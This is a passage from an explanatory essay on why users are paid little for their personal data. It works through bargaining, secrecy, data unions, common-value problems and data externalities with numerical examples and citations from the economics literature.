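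The dividend responds this little to revenue partly because the users are identical. If their costs differed and the platform could not tell them apart, it might raise the dividend to attract more of them when their data became more valuable, as in the earlier example where it offered half of v. Kudva and Aswani leave the case of differing costs to future work. They suggest that large technology companies pay no dividends because the companies believe users already gain more from the service than they lose by sharing data. That would explain the lack of payment without appealing to secrecy, but the model does not measure how much real users gain or lose.

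Kudva and Aswani recognise that only companies know the data's value, but they do not build this into their model. Their users never need to know the platform's revenue, because the dividends and the level of protection are enough to decide what to share. The level of protection affects c because it determines the chance of a breach. A platform that hid its spending on security would therefore be hiding information about the user's own loss, which is the common-values problem that Maskin and Tirole studied in 1992.

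## When users set the price, secrecy earns the platform a rent

The platform pays only $20 in the running example because it makes the offer. Suppose instead that the user has a legal right to name a price, or that a union names one for its members, and the platform can only accept or refuse. The user still knows c but not v, and the platform buys if v is at least the price.

### The user's best price

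A higher price earns more from each sale but makes a sale less likely. If F(p) is the chance that v is below the price p, the user sells with probability 1 − F(p), and their expected gain is

(p − c) × (1 − F(p)).

Raising the price by $1 earns the user an extra dollar if the platform still buys, which has probability 1 − F(p). But it loses the whole sale, worth p − c to the user, if v falls within that dollar. The chance of this is roughly f(p), the density of v at p. At the best price the two effects balance, so 1 − F(p) = (p − c) × f(p), which gives the pricing rule

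p = c + (1 − F(p))/f(p).

The user asks for their cost plus a markup, which is larger when a small price rise is unlikely to lose the sale. In the running example, 1 − F(p) is (100 − p)/100 and f(p) is 1/100, so the markup is 100 − p. The rule becomes p = 20 + 100 − p, so the best price is $60.

The platform accepts the $60 price four times in ten. The user gains $40 from each sale, or $16 on average. When the platform buys, v averages $80, so it gains $20 per sale, or $8 on average. The remaining $8 of the $32 surplus is lost because the platform refuses to buy when v is between $20 and $60. This also happens four times in ten, and each refused trade would have created $20 of surplus on average.

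The platform's $8 is an information rent, which it keeps because the user cannot tell a platform with v at $95 from one with v at $65. Hermalin shows that when values are evenly spread, the user cannot do better than a single price by offering a menu meant to separate the two, such as one that includes a lower price for a smaller chance of getting the data. A user who knew v would ask for a cent less than v whenever it was above $20, and would collect almost all of the $32.

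| Who names the price | Platform's value | User's average gain | Platform's average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Secret | $0 | $32 | $0 |
| Platform | Public | $0 | $32 | $0 |
| User | Secret | $16 | $8 | $8 |
| User | Public | $32 | $0 | $0 |

A user who can set the price therefore gains $16 from knowing v, while a user who cannot set it gains nothing. Being able to set the price is worth $16 even to a user who never learns v.

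When the user sets the price, all trades can still happen despite the platform's secrecy. If v were equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100, the user would still ask for $60, and the platform would always buy. Secrecy would then shift $20 on average from the user to the platform without reducing their combined gain.

Partial disclosure can help both sides. Suppose the platform had to reveal only whether v was above or below $50. A user who learned v was above $50 would still ask for $60, but one who learned it was below would ask for $35. The lower price would allow some trades that would otherwise fail, raising the user's average gain to $18.25 and the platform's to about $9.13.

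These figures assume that the user can stick to one price. A user whose offer of $60 fails learns that v is below $60, and would now do best to ask for $40. If v is $70, a platform that expects this will turn down the first offer, because waiting raises its gain from $10 to $30. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller who can keep cutting the price quickly will end up charging little more than cost, so a user in that position gets almost none of the surplus despite making all the offers. Knowing v could then be worth nearly $32 to the user, since a user who knows that v is $70 has no reason to lower a price of $69.99. A union with a published price list may find it easier to hold firm than one person would.

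### When both sides have secrets

Platforms rarely know exactly how much a particular user minds sharing data. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that two-sided secrecy of this kind generally makes some loss unavoidable, whoever has the bargaining power. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of a single indivisible good who each know only their own value for it. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within their respective ranges, which overlap. If both sides must be willing to take part once they know their own values, and no outsider contributes money, no bargaining procedure leads to trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the good more.

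To see why, suppose that v and c are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Completing every worthwhile trade requires knowing both figures, but the platform wants to understate v to pay less, and the user wants to overstate c to get more. One way to remove both temptations is to charge the platform the user's reported c and pay the user the platform's reported v. Each side's report then affects whether they trade but not the price that side pays or receives, so neither gains by lying.

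With v at $70 and c at $20, the platform pays $20 and the user receives $70. Each gains $50, which is the whole surplus, so someone else has to supply the $50 difference between the two payments. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* also derives, without assuming a particular payment rule, that getting both sides to be honest in this example costs twice the surplus the trade creates. The surplus averages $16.67, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider would have to contribute at least that much on average.

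An entry fee could cover the shortfall if everyone were willing to pay it. But a platform with v near $0 or a user with c near $100 expects to gain almost nothing, so both would stay away. They might agree to the fee before the platform learns v and the user learns c, when each could still hope for a large gain, and Hermalin proves that contracts signed this early can achieve every worthwhile trade. But most platforms already have a good idea of v when they write their terms of service.

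The theorem does not apply to the running example, where both sides know c and the platform's offer of $20 completes every worthwhile trade. It also does not apply if each side has only a few possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, with the amounts multiplied by ten, a user's cost is either $10 or $40 and the platform's value is either $0 or $30. A fixed price of $20 works perfectly, because the only worthwhile trade is between the $10 user and the $30 platform, and both accept that price.

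Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between. When v and c are evenly spread from $0 to $100, there is an equilibrium in which the platform offers two thirds of v plus $8.33, and the user asks for two thirds of c plus $25. If v is $70 and c is $20, the platform offers $55, the user asks for $38.33, and they trade at $46.67. If v is instead $40, the platform offers $35 and they don't trade, although a trade would have created $20 of value.

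In this equilibrium, the two sides trade only when v exceeds c by at least $25. This happens 28% of the time instead of the ideal 50%, but the missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still realise about 84% of the possible surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can do better on average in this case.

Each side gains about $7.03 under sealed offers. If one side names a price instead, the total gain falls to $12.50, with $8.33 going to the side that names the price and $4.17 to the other. Gaining the right to name the price would double the user's average gain from $4.17 to $8.33. Learning v as well would double it again, to $16.67.

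A price set by someone who knows neither figure can still secure much of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves that if the median v is above the median c, any fixed price between the two medians secures at least half the possible gains. In the even-spread example, where both medians are $50, a fixed price of $50 secures 75%. McAfee also notes that the loss per trader becomes very small in large markets, but how fast it shrinks depends on the side with fewer traders. Data markets have millions of users but often only a few platforms, so the loss may not be very small there.

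Real bargaining can lose more than the theorem requires. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) examined about 265,000 negotiations at American wholesale used-car auctions. In more than half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and the failures cost 12–23% of the possible gains. Private information alone explained only $9 to $59 of the loss per car, while actual bargaining fell short of the best feasible procedure by $223 to $1,123. A new data union and a platform would have less experience than these professionals, who were trading a familiar product, and might lose even more through the way they bargained.

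### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) give the best-known modern statement of the bargaining-power view. They object that companies usually treat data as capital they created by observing people, which ignores users' part in producing it. Treating data at least partly as labour would give users a reason to contribute better data and a claim to a share of the proceeds. But they warn that this may conflict with the short-term interests of "data monopsonists", buyers powerful enough to hold down the price.

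Workers with only one possible employer would not earn more just by learning what the firm charged for its products. They would need another job to go to, or a way to refuse the wage together. The table above shows the same pattern for users. The bargaining-power view explains low pay without assuming that users are mistaken about anything.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, extend the argument to AI. They say companies exploit their bargaining power in billions of small exchanges of data for services, each of which seems unimportant to the user. They also expect free competition among sellers to drive the price of information towards zero, because copying it costs almost nothing. They therefore think sellers need some market power to be paid at all, whereas Laudon had hoped for a market in which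 buyers would bid up the price of personal data.

They propose that journalists, researchers, online communities and other groups pool their data and appoint trusted representatives to negotiate with AI companies. The groups would also try to stop the companies from getting the same data elsewhere without paying. Researchers would develop better estimates of what data contributes to a model, so that the representatives could recognise a good deal. In the running example, collective negotiation would let users name a price, and the estimates would help them choose it.

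Vincent and colleagues suggest that the most basic obstacle may be competition law, because authorities could treat a group of sellers who agree on a price as a cartel. They want regulators to declare such groups lawful, although they acknowledge in a footnote that labour cartels can also harm markets. The running example shows why a regulator might hesitate. A union that asks for $60 without knowing v wins $16 for its member, but loses $8 of the surplus that the platform's own $20 offer would have realised. Better information about v would reduce this loss, so supporters of collective bargaining have a reason to want disclosure too.

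### What data unions have achieved

*Data Cooperatives* (2025) defines a data union as a group of people who join together to negotiate better terms, such as payment or stronger privacy, when they give data to a third party. A data cooperative focuses mainly on how its members govern and use their shared data.

Swash, one of the best-known data unions, has its members install a browser extension that records their browsing. It pools the records and sells access to businesses. Digital Green, a development organisation, reports that Swash had 60,000 members in December 2021 and passed 70% of the proceeds on to them. Swash did not bargain with the platforms its members used. Its core business, according to *What is Swash and is it really changing data ownership?* (2021), was selling a market-intelligence product. Members gained a second buyer for their browsing records, but they still had to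 accept the terms and price set by search engines and social networks, which could go on collecting data as before.

Marketing Brew's *these groups want to collect your data in exchange for crypto* (2022) counted six more data unions on the infrastructure that Swash used, whose backers were still pitching to data marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon. Streamr, which launched the original framework for these unions, paid for its work largely by issuing a cryptocurrency. By the middle of 2026, it had effectively suspended salaries, had about $133,540 left in cash and was devoting its development work to a video app (Streamr, 2026). Its money ran short after it stopped funding itself this way in February 2026, so its decline is weak evidence that data unions cannot work. But the decline leaves them without one of their main technical backers, and in 2025 Vincent and colleagues wrote that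 large-scale collective bargaining over information had yet to materialise.

People who are paid to work on AI data can organise in more conventional ways than users can. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect data workers around the world and support them in labour disputes. These workers sort training data, moderate content and give feedback that improves models. They can stop this work by striking, whereas a user who wants to withhold data usually has to give up the service as well.

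### Why members might not hold out

A data union needs enough members for its refusal to matter, and most users have little reason to make an effort. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) concedes that few people care enough about the unfairness of the data economy to keep fighting it. It suggests that data co-ops could rely on a small, committed staff, as labour unions do, since most labour union members do little more than pay their dues. This would make joining easier, but the union could still fail if the platform could replace its members with other users whose data revealed much the same information.

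Members may also undercut the union. Suppose the union asks for $60 per member, and a platform whose v is $50 refuses. Any member could then sell privately for $35, leaving both the member and the platform $15 better off. Even a platform whose v is $70 might refuse the union's price, hoping that members would start selling privately. The union would then face the same problem as a single user who cannot commit to one price, and would also have to stop its members from cutting theirs.

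A union could punish members who defect. *Establishing the Price of Privacy in Federated Data Trading* (2021) simulates groups of 50 and 100 people who sell data together, with penalties for free riders. The scheme assumes that members earn more by selling through the group than on their own, yet some still free-ride. More members free-ride as the threshold in the penalty rule increases, and fewer do when the scheme adjusts how much information members provide so that they reach the group's target sooner.

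Rewards might hold a group together better than penalties. *Data Consortia* (2019) suggests that members who do not use a service could agree to switch to it together if the provider gave them all a discount. The provider would gain new customers, and anyone who left the group would lose the discount. But this works best when members have a choice of providers, in which case each already has some bargaining power.

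## When the platform's value is news about the user's own loss

So far, the user's cost c has not depended on the data's value to the platform, so a user could accept an offer of $21 without asking why the platform had made it. With common values, as with the insurer that pays extra for records of bad risks, the user can learn something about their own loss from the offer.

Insurance used to be the standard example of a market where customers know their risks better than the company does. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez argue in *Inverse Selection* (2026) that big data and AI have reversed this in many cases. For instance, a driver may know how often they drive at night, while the insurer knows how night driving correlates with other causes of accidents. In their model, the insurer can earn more by tailoring contracts to different customers, but those contracts may reveal what it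 has learned about their risks. Its profits rise substantially when customers don't infer this from the contracts they are offered.

### Akerlof's market in reverse

*Smart Buyers* (Burkart and Lee, 2016) studies trades in which the buyer knows more than the seller about what the seller is giving up. An earlier version (Burkart and Lee, 2012) gives the example of Microsoft, which in 1981 paid a small company $75,000 for the rights to an operating system and then licensed a renamed version to IBM for royalties. The small company would surely have asked for more if it had understood what the system could earn.

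This is Akerlof's used-car problem with the roles reversed. The better-informed buyer wants to understate the value of what it is buying, so the seller worries about accepting too little. In Akerlof's market the best cars are the first to go unsold, but here the least valuable goods are, because the buyer can't get them at a price low enough to be worth paying. *Asymmetric solutions to asymmetric information problems* (2021) calls this a "market for gems".

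That paper also points out that someone who buys a bad car finds out by driving it, while someone who sells a gem may never learn what it was. Users are like the gem seller. If an insurer raises a premium, the customer is unlikely to trace the increase to a record they shared two years earlier, so users may not learn from experience to be suspicious.

In most of Burkart and Lee's examples, the seller gives up the chance to sell to somebody else, and the buyer knows better what that chance is worth. Unlike the seller of an operating system, users can usually sell the same record again. Unless a deal is exclusive, they mainly give up protection from harm, so the platform's value would have to reveal what that protection is worth to them.

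### A single price

Suppose every dollar the platform earns from the data costs the user 50 cents, so c = v/2. As before, v is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the platform knows it. The user knows that c = v/2 but not the value of either. Every trade creates a surplus of v/2, which averages $25. If v were public, the platform would offer v/2, every trade would go ahead, and the platform would keep the whole surplus.

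Now suppose v is secret and the platform can only offer a price p for all the data. It will do so only if v is at least p. A user who works this out knows that v lies between p and $100 and so averages (p + 100)/2. Their own cost, which is half of v, averages (p + 100)/4. They should accept only if

p ≥ (p + 100)/4,

which means that p must be at least $33.33. At that price, v averages $66.67 when the platform buys, c averages $33.33, and users break even.

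Platforms with v below $33.33 buy nothing. They make up a third of the cases, but the least valuable third, so the expected surplus falls only from $25 to $22.22. The platform gets all of this surplus and also bears the whole loss from secrecy, because users would have gained nothing on average even if v had been public.

Individual users' gains and losses differ widely from the average. If v is $100, the user loses $50 by sharing and receives $33.33. If v is $40, the user loses $20 and receives the same $33.33. Users therefore lose from the trade if their data is worth more than $66.67 and gain if it is worth less. If v were published, each user would receive exactly what they lose by sharing, which would help users with the more valuable data at the expense of the rest.

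A user who ignores what the offer reveals about their loss does worse. Before any offer arrives, v averages $50 and c averages $25, so this user accepts $25. But only platforms with v of at least $25 offer it. Among those, v averages $62.50 and c averages $31.25, so the user loses $6.25 per trade. Trade happens three times in four, so the user's average loss over all cases is about $4.69. The platform's average gain over all cases is $28.13, more than it would get if v were public. Total surplus averages $23.44, which is higher than with wary users because the lower price lets more trades go ahead.

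Here the first view of why users receive little has a real basis. When c was fixed at $20, a user who learned v had no reason to change their answer. When c depends on v, a user who accepts $25 is making a mistake, and knowing v would correct it. Secrecy alone does not cause the loss, however, since wary users who know just as little about v break even. (A user who can name the price also has much less to fear. Someone who ignores the link between v and c would ask for $62.50, while the best price is $66.67, and the error costs only 13 cents on average. Asking for a high price already protects them.)

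The stakes rise as the user's loss gets closer to the platform's gain. If c is kv, where k is the share of the platform's value that comes at the user's expense, the lowest acceptable price is

p = 100k/(2 − k).

With k at 0.9, this is $81.82. Four in five trades no longer happen, and the surplus falls from $5 to $1.65. A user who ignored the news would accept $45 and lose $20.25 per trade. If k were 1, the platform's gain would be entirely the user's loss, and a wary user would hold out for $100, which no platform would gain by paying.

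Even so, more trades happen in this market than in Akerlof's. In the earlier car example, the buyer valued every car 1.5 times as much as the seller did, and no cars sold. With the same ratio here, c is two thirds of v, the lowest price the user will accept is $50, and half of the trades still happen. A platform can always offer $66.67, the most that sharing could cost the user, and any platform with a higher v can afford it. The corresponding safe price for a car buyer is $0, which no seller would accept for a car of any value.

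Competition could solve the problem. If two platforms both knew v and could make equal use of the data, they would bid the price up to v, and the user would receive more than c without having to work anything out. Burkart and Lee give several reasons why this may not happen. Finding out what an asset is worth is costly, and a rival has little reason to do it if an informed bidder is already present. The seller may have to search for a second buyer without knowing whether it will be worthwhile. And if the bidders know different things, the winning price may not reveal everything the winner knows.

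### Buying less to prove a low value

A platform with a v of $20 could profitably pay the user's true cost of $10, but users would have no reason to believe that their data is worth only $20 to it, since every platform would like them to believe that. Burkart and Lee show that the platform can prove its claim by buying only part of the data. Forgoing the rest costs a high-value platform more than a low-value one, so only a platform with little to gain will settle for a small purchase.

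Let q(v) be the fraction that a platform of value v buys, and let it pay the user's true cost, v/2 for the whole record and proportionately less for a part. A platform could pretend that its value was w instead. It would then buy the fraction q(w) at the rate w/2 and gain

q(w) × (v − w/2).

Honesty is the platform's best policy only if this is highest at w = v. Setting its slope to zero there gives

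q′(v) × v/2 = q(v)/2, or q′(v)/q(v) = 1/v.

The fraction must therefore rise in proportion to v. A platform with v = $100 can buy everything, because c is at most $50 and no user would refuse that price. So q(100) = 1, and q(v) = v/100.

For example, a platform whose v is $60 buys 60% of the data at a rate of $30, pays $18 and gains $18. If it pretended that v was $40, it would buy 40% at a rate of $20 and gain only $16. Pretending that v was $80 would also yield $16. Every user now receives exactly what they lose by selling, so even a user who knows nothing about v beforehand is no worse off.

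But the proof reduces the average surplus. Each trade yields a surplus of (v/100) × (v/2), or v²/200, which averages $16.67, compared with $22.22 under one price. The average is lower because a platform with v at $60 now leaves 40% of the data unbought, when it could have bought all of it for $33.33 under one price.

| What happens when c = v/2 | User's average gain | Platform's average gain | Total surplus |
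|---|---|---|---|
| v is public | $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| One price, wary users | $0 | $22.22 | $22.22 |
| One price, users ignore the news | −$4.69 | $28.13 | $23.44 |
| Partial purchases reveal v | $0 | $16.67 | $16.67 |

When k is 0.9, platforms have to cut their purchases much further. The fraction becomes (v/100)⁹, so a platform whose v is $90 buys 39% of the data and one whose v is $50 buys 0.2%. The surplus is about $0.91 out of a possible $5.

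A platform could buy part of a user's data by taking fewer months of browsing history or fewer categories of information. If the data were indivisible, it could commit to buying with probability v/100, which has the same effect in the model but is hard to imagine in terms of service. The fractions above also depend on half the data bringing half the gain. If the first few months of a history brought in most of the profit, the platform would lose little by giving up the rest, so it would have to buy even less to prove anything.

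The model makes the testable prediction that larger purchases carry a higher unit price, rather than the quantity discount buyers usually expect. For instance, 80% of the data sells at a rate of $40 per whole record, while 40% sells at a rate of $20. Burkart and Lee point out that in Akerlof's problem, larger quantities sell at lower unit prices. Researchers who pooled the two kinds of market might find no pattern and wrongly conclude that private information did not matter.

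### Which outcomes are equilibria

One price and partial purchases both seem possible, and Maskin and Tirole's 1992 paper on common values offers a way to narrow down the outcomes. In their game, the principal can make some choices after the agent has signed, so a platform could propose the full schedule of partial purchases as a single menu. The user breaks even whichever item the platform picks, so they can safely sign regardless of what they believe about v. *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (Nishimura, 2021) uses the term "best safe allocation" for the contract with this property that is best for every type of principal. In this example, it is the schedule just derived.

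Maskin and Tirole prove that the equilibrium outcomes are the feasible ones in which every type of principal does at least as well as in the best safe allocation. No type will accept less, because it could propose the safe menu and users would accept. Any feasible outcome that meets this condition can be an equilibrium, because users may respond to any other proposal by suspecting that v is high and refusing.

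The single price of $33.33 fails this test because a platform with v at $40 would gain $6.67 from it but $8 from the safe menu. A combination of the two outcomes passes, in which platforms with v above $50 buy everything for $37.50 and those below $50 buy the fraction v/100 as before. A platform at exactly $50 gains $12.50 either way, every platform above it does better than under the safe menu, and users still break even. The surplus is about $20.83.

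The theorem therefore leaves a range of possible outcomes. Economists often narrow such a range with the intuitive criterion, under which users who receive an unexpected offer consider who could gain by making it. Suppose that, in the mixed outcome, a platform offers $32 for 90% of the data. A platform with v at $52 would gain $14.80 instead of $14.50, but one with v at $80 would gain $40 instead of $42.50. Only platforms with v between about $49 and $55 would benefit from making the offer. The user can conclude that 90% of the data costs them less than $25, so they should accept. Such offers would draw the lowest-value platforms out of the group paying $37.50, and the mixed outcome would unravel.

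Burkart and Lee prove that only full revelation survives this test, and Nishimura extends the result to trades in which the other side also has private information. The surviving outcome is the worst equilibrium for the principal, and here it also creates the least surplus. Balkenborg and Makris (2015), in *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems*, propose a different equilibrium, chosen so that no other feasible outcome is better for every type of principal. Nishimura observes that each approach relies on an imagined speech by the principal and leaves open which speech is more convincing. Users scrolling through terms of service are unlikely to follow either speech, so the intuitive criterion is a doubtful guide to consumer platforms. It may be better suited to negotiations between companies with lawyers.

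The theorem also requires that, under some belief that rules out no type of principal, no feasible outcome beats the best safe allocation for some types without hurting others. A later version of Nishimura's paper reports that this condition is not always enough, citing Dosis's *On the informed principal model with common values* (2022). Dosis gives other conditions for finding the equilibria, with results that differ significantly from Maskin and Tirole's. However, Dosis's 2019 working paper shows that the theorem's conclusion holds even without the condition if the principal can offer only contracts in which the agent has nothing to report after signing. The menus in this example are of that kind, since the platform makes all the choices once the user has agreed.

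### Which uses of data fit

Whether this applies to a particular deal depends on how c changes as v rises. Kartik and Zhong (2019), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, use this relationship to classify markets with a well-informed buyer. If the seller's cost rises with the buyer's value, the seller faces adverse selection, as in the example above. If the cost is constant, the seller has an ordinary pricing problem. If the cost falls as the buyer's value rises, selection favours the seller.

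Personalised pricing probably fits the first case. A shop that learns how much a customer would pay for a flight can charge more, and the extra revenue comes from the customer. If the data did nothing else, c would equal v, and a customer who understood this would not sell at any price the shop would pay. Some data also lets the shop offer discounts to people who would not otherwise buy, which creates a gain and brings k below 1. Data that identifies people with a weakness, such as problem gamblers, may be worse, because the harm can exceed what the company earns.

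Some AI training data may belong here too. If a translator's corrections are valuable because they help a model replace the translator, a high v is bad news about the translator's future income, and the developer probably knows more about that than the translator does. A company's confidential code fits less clearly. It may be useful for training and damaging if leaked, but the company already knows how sensitive it is and would learn little from the developer's offer.

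Other uses leave c roughly constant, as in the earlier bakery example. A software company that uses crash records to find faults does not hurt its users more when the records are more useful. In such cases, the user can ignore what the offer implies about v.

Data that improves the user's own service may fit the favourable case. Suppose c is $45 − v/2, so that it averages $20 but falls as the data becomes more useful. A user who ignored the news would ask for at least $20, while one who understood that only platforms with a high enough v make offers would accept $16. Suspicion would be a mistake here, as trust was before. (There is some evidence, discussed later, that people ask for more when they learn that a use is commercial, but commercial uses can fall into any of the three groups.)

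Users often don't know which group a platform belongs to, and offering partial purchases would not help them find out. A platform's gain from a menu item depends on v and the price, not on c. Two platforms that each value a record at $60, one to recommend films and the other to find problem gamblers, would therefore choose the same item. Burkart and Lee prove a similar result for payments tied to the buyer's revenue, the royalty-like remedy discussed later. They show that when the buyer has private information about both its own gains and the seller's loss, no equilibrium fully reveals the loss.

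Suppose half of platforms use data harmlessly, so the user's loss c is zero, and for the other half c is v/2, where v is the data's value to the platform. If users cannot tell the two kinds apart and platforms can offer only a single price, the lowest price a wary user accepts is $14.29. A harmless platform pays this even though the user loses nothing, and a harmful platform with v at $100 pays the same when the user loses $50. The harmless platform would pay less if it could prove how it used the data, even without revealing what the data was worth.

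## Why data may be cheap even when everyone knows its value

The discussion so far has assumed that a user who refuses the platform's offer loses nothing. In practice, refusing may not protect a user's privacy, because a platform can learn about them from people who resemble them. According to the fourth view, this data externality keeps pay low. Users might therefore accept very little even if they know exactly how much the platform earns from their data.

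In the working-paper version of *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2019) give the example of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app that could read their news feeds and messages, which also contained information about other people. The company was eventually able to infer valuable information about more than 50 million users, or roughly 185 for each person who installed the app.

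### Paying only for the privacy that is left

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that wants to predict a characteristic of each user, such as their tastes. The characteristic is a number called the user's type, and the user's data is that number plus random noise. The platform uses all the data it has bought to estimate every user's type, including those of people who sold it nothing. The paper measures the platform's information about a user by how much the data reduces the average squared error of its estimate. If types have a variance of 1, this measure ranges from 0, when the platform can only guess the average, to 1, when it knows the type exactly.

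The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and both sides know what the information is worth to each of them. The lowest payment a user will accept is

privacy value × (information if the user shares − information if the user refuses),

where the privacy value is the user's loss per unit of information. What other people share is the same in both cases, so the platform pays nothing for what it can learn from them.

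Suppose there are two users whose types have a correlation of r, and the noise in their data also has a variance of 1. If only one shares, the platform has 1/2 a unit of information about that user and r²/2 about the other. If both share, it has 2/(4 − r²) about each. A user's own decision to share therefore adds

2/(4 − r²) − r²/2.

Suppose each unit of information is worth $100 to the platform and costs the user $80 in lost privacy. If the two users have nothing in common, r is 0 and each user's data adds 0.5 units. The platform earns $50 from that data and pays $40, which exactly covers the user's privacy loss. If r is 0.8 and both users share, the platform has 0.595 units about each user, of which the user's own data adds only 0.275. The platform earns $59.52 per user and pays $22.02. Each user loses $47.62 worth of privacy, so each ends up $25.60 worse off than if nobody had sold data.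 They still accept, because a user who refused would also be $25.60 worse off if the other shared.

If r is 0.9, the platform can buy both users' data for $17.76 each, or $35.51 in total, which is less than the $40 it would pay for one user's data alone. The total is below $40 whenever r is above about 0.85.

The platform's right to make the offer explains only part of this. In the running example, that right left the user no better off, whereas here users end up worse off. Letting users name their own prices would also help less than it did there, even if they knew exactly what the platform earned. At a correlation of 0.8, the platform earns $119.05 from both users' data and $82 from either user's alone, so it will pay at most $37.05 to add one user's data to the other's. If both users charge that much, they receive $74.10 between them. To get more, they would have to refuse jointly, as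 a data union would let them do.

The platform's low price depends on what each user expects the other to do. At any price between $22.02 and $40, each will sell if the other does and refuse if the other refuses. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that users settle on the outcome the platform prefers. A platform that couldn't count on this could use divide and conquer, which *The Economics of Social Data* applies to data. It would offer one user $40, enough to persuade them whatever the other did, and the other $22.02. This would cost $62.02, still far less than the $119.05 the data earns.

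### When closing the market raises welfare

When privacy is worth $80 per unit to users and information is worth $100 per unit to the platform, trade creates more value than it destroys, although users lose out. Suppose privacy is worth $150 per unit instead. If the two users had nothing in common, the platform would have to pay each of them $75 for data that earned it $50, so it wouldn't buy. If r is 0.8, it can pay each user $41.29 and make a profit of $18.24 per user, while each user ends up $48 worse off. Closing the market would then save $29.76 per user. It would save some amount at any privacy value between $100 and about $216, above which the platform stops buying.

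People can also lose without selling anything. Suppose one user values privacy at $50 per unit and another at $300. The platform buys only the first user's data, for $25, and earns $50 from what it learns about that user and $32 from what it learns about the second. The second user receives nothing and loses $96 worth of privacy. The trade produces a net loss of $39 across the platform and both users.

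Acemoglu and colleagues give a general condition for closing the market to raise welfare. They divide users into those who value their privacy less than the platform values the information, who always sell in equilibrium, and those who value it more. Closing the market helps if this inequality holds:

net harm to high-privacy users from low-privacy users' data alone > net gain from information about low-privacy users if everyone shared.

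This test is cautious because it uses the smallest possible harm and the largest possible gain. The two users who value privacy at $150 fail it because neither is a low-privacy user, but closing the market would still benefit them.

Even weak correlations can make the market harmful overall. In one of the paper's examples, two communities have ten members each, and the correlation between members of the same community is 0.05. If privacy is worth $90 per unit in one community and $300 in the other, a correlation of about 0.11 between the communities is enough.

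Closing the market here means ending the trade in data while keeping the service. The calculation treats all information about a user as harmful to them. If better predictions also improved the user's service, closing the market would be harder to justify.

Competition between platforms may help users without raising total welfare. If the two $80 users with a correlation of 0.8 join different platforms, and neither platform can learn about the other's user, each user receives $40 and breaks even. But total surplus falls from $23.81 to $20, because each platform has less data to predict with. Separating the users raises total surplus if one of them values privacy too much to ever sell, because the other user can then no longer expose them.

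A trusted intermediary could instead transform the data before passing it on, so that the platform learned nothing about anyone who refused to share. The two $80 users would then each receive $47.62, their full loss from sharing, because refusing would protect them completely. Acemoglu and colleagues, who call this method decorrelation, acknowledge that it works only if the intermediary is fully reliable.

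### Identified and anonymous data

Acemoglu and colleagues take the value of privacy as given. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan derive it from the prices consumers face. An intermediary buys data on how much consumers would pay for a product and sells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices. If consumers already know their own tastes, they lose 1.5 times as much from the data as the producer gains.

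Suppose exact knowledge of one consumer's tastes is worth $20 to the producer and costs the consumer $30. If consumers have nothing in common, no price will suit both. But if other people's data already reveals half of that information, the consumer's own decision to share adds only $15 of harm. The intermediary can pay the consumer $15, charge the producer $20 and keep $5. Trade is profitable whenever other people's data provides more than a third of the information, even though it makes consumers and the producer, taken together, worse off.

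The intermediary can also remove names from the data, so that the producer has to charge all participating consumers the same price, based on average demand. This lowers the data's value to the producer but lowers the payments to consumers by more. Anonymity doesn't help consumers who refuse to share their data, because the producer guesses their tastes from other people's data with or without names. The table shows the results when consumers know their own tastes and the correlation between any two consumers' tastes is 0.5.

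| Consumers | Pay per consumer, identified data | Pay per consumer, anonymous data | Intermediary's profit, identified data | Intermediary's profit, anonymous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $22.50 | $15 | −$5 | $0 |
| 10 | $16.50 | $3 | $35 | $80 |
| 1 million | $15 | $0.00003 | $5 million | $10 million |

The intermediary pays $30 in total for anonymous data, whether there are two consumers or a million, because each person has less effect on the average as the group grows. At a correlation of 0.8, the total falls from $15.60 for two consumers towards $12 as more people join. With identified data, the payment per person levels off at $15, because nobody else's data can reveal the part of a consumer's tastes that is unique to them.

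When consumers are alike before anyone sees their data, the intermediary anonymizes the data exactly when doing so increases the combined gains of everyone involved. It would therefore keep names attached to data that helps match people with products they like. An earlier version of *The Economics of Social Data* describes a recommendation system that passes on each person's tastes but only average information about how much people will pay.

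The trade can be inefficient even when the choice about names is efficient. In the million-person market, the producer gains $10 per consumer by adjusting its price to demand, but each consumer loses $15 as a result and receives almost nothing in return. Consumers' willingness to accept so little is therefore poor evidence that they don't care about privacy.

Data externalities can also benefit people. Suppose patients differ in how much they would benefit from a new therapy, but a common health shock distorts all their impressions of it in the same way. By pooling their data, they could identify the distortion and judge the therapy better. But one patient's data says little about another's benefit unless the other shares too, so the intermediary cannot buy the data cheaply. It makes no profit and doesn't collect the data, even when sharing would raise welfare.

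Externalities can raise pay when people want the platform to know more about them. *Digital gold?* (Charlson, 2022) studies services such as personalised medicine, where providing data takes time but better predictions help the participant. Suppose someone values that time at $20 and an accurate prediction at $15. If nobody else's data helps with the prediction, they will take part for $5. If other people's data already provides $10 of the benefit, they will want $15, because taking part adds only $5 of benefit. Externalities therefore make data cheap mainly when its use harms the people concerned.

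### What one record is worth

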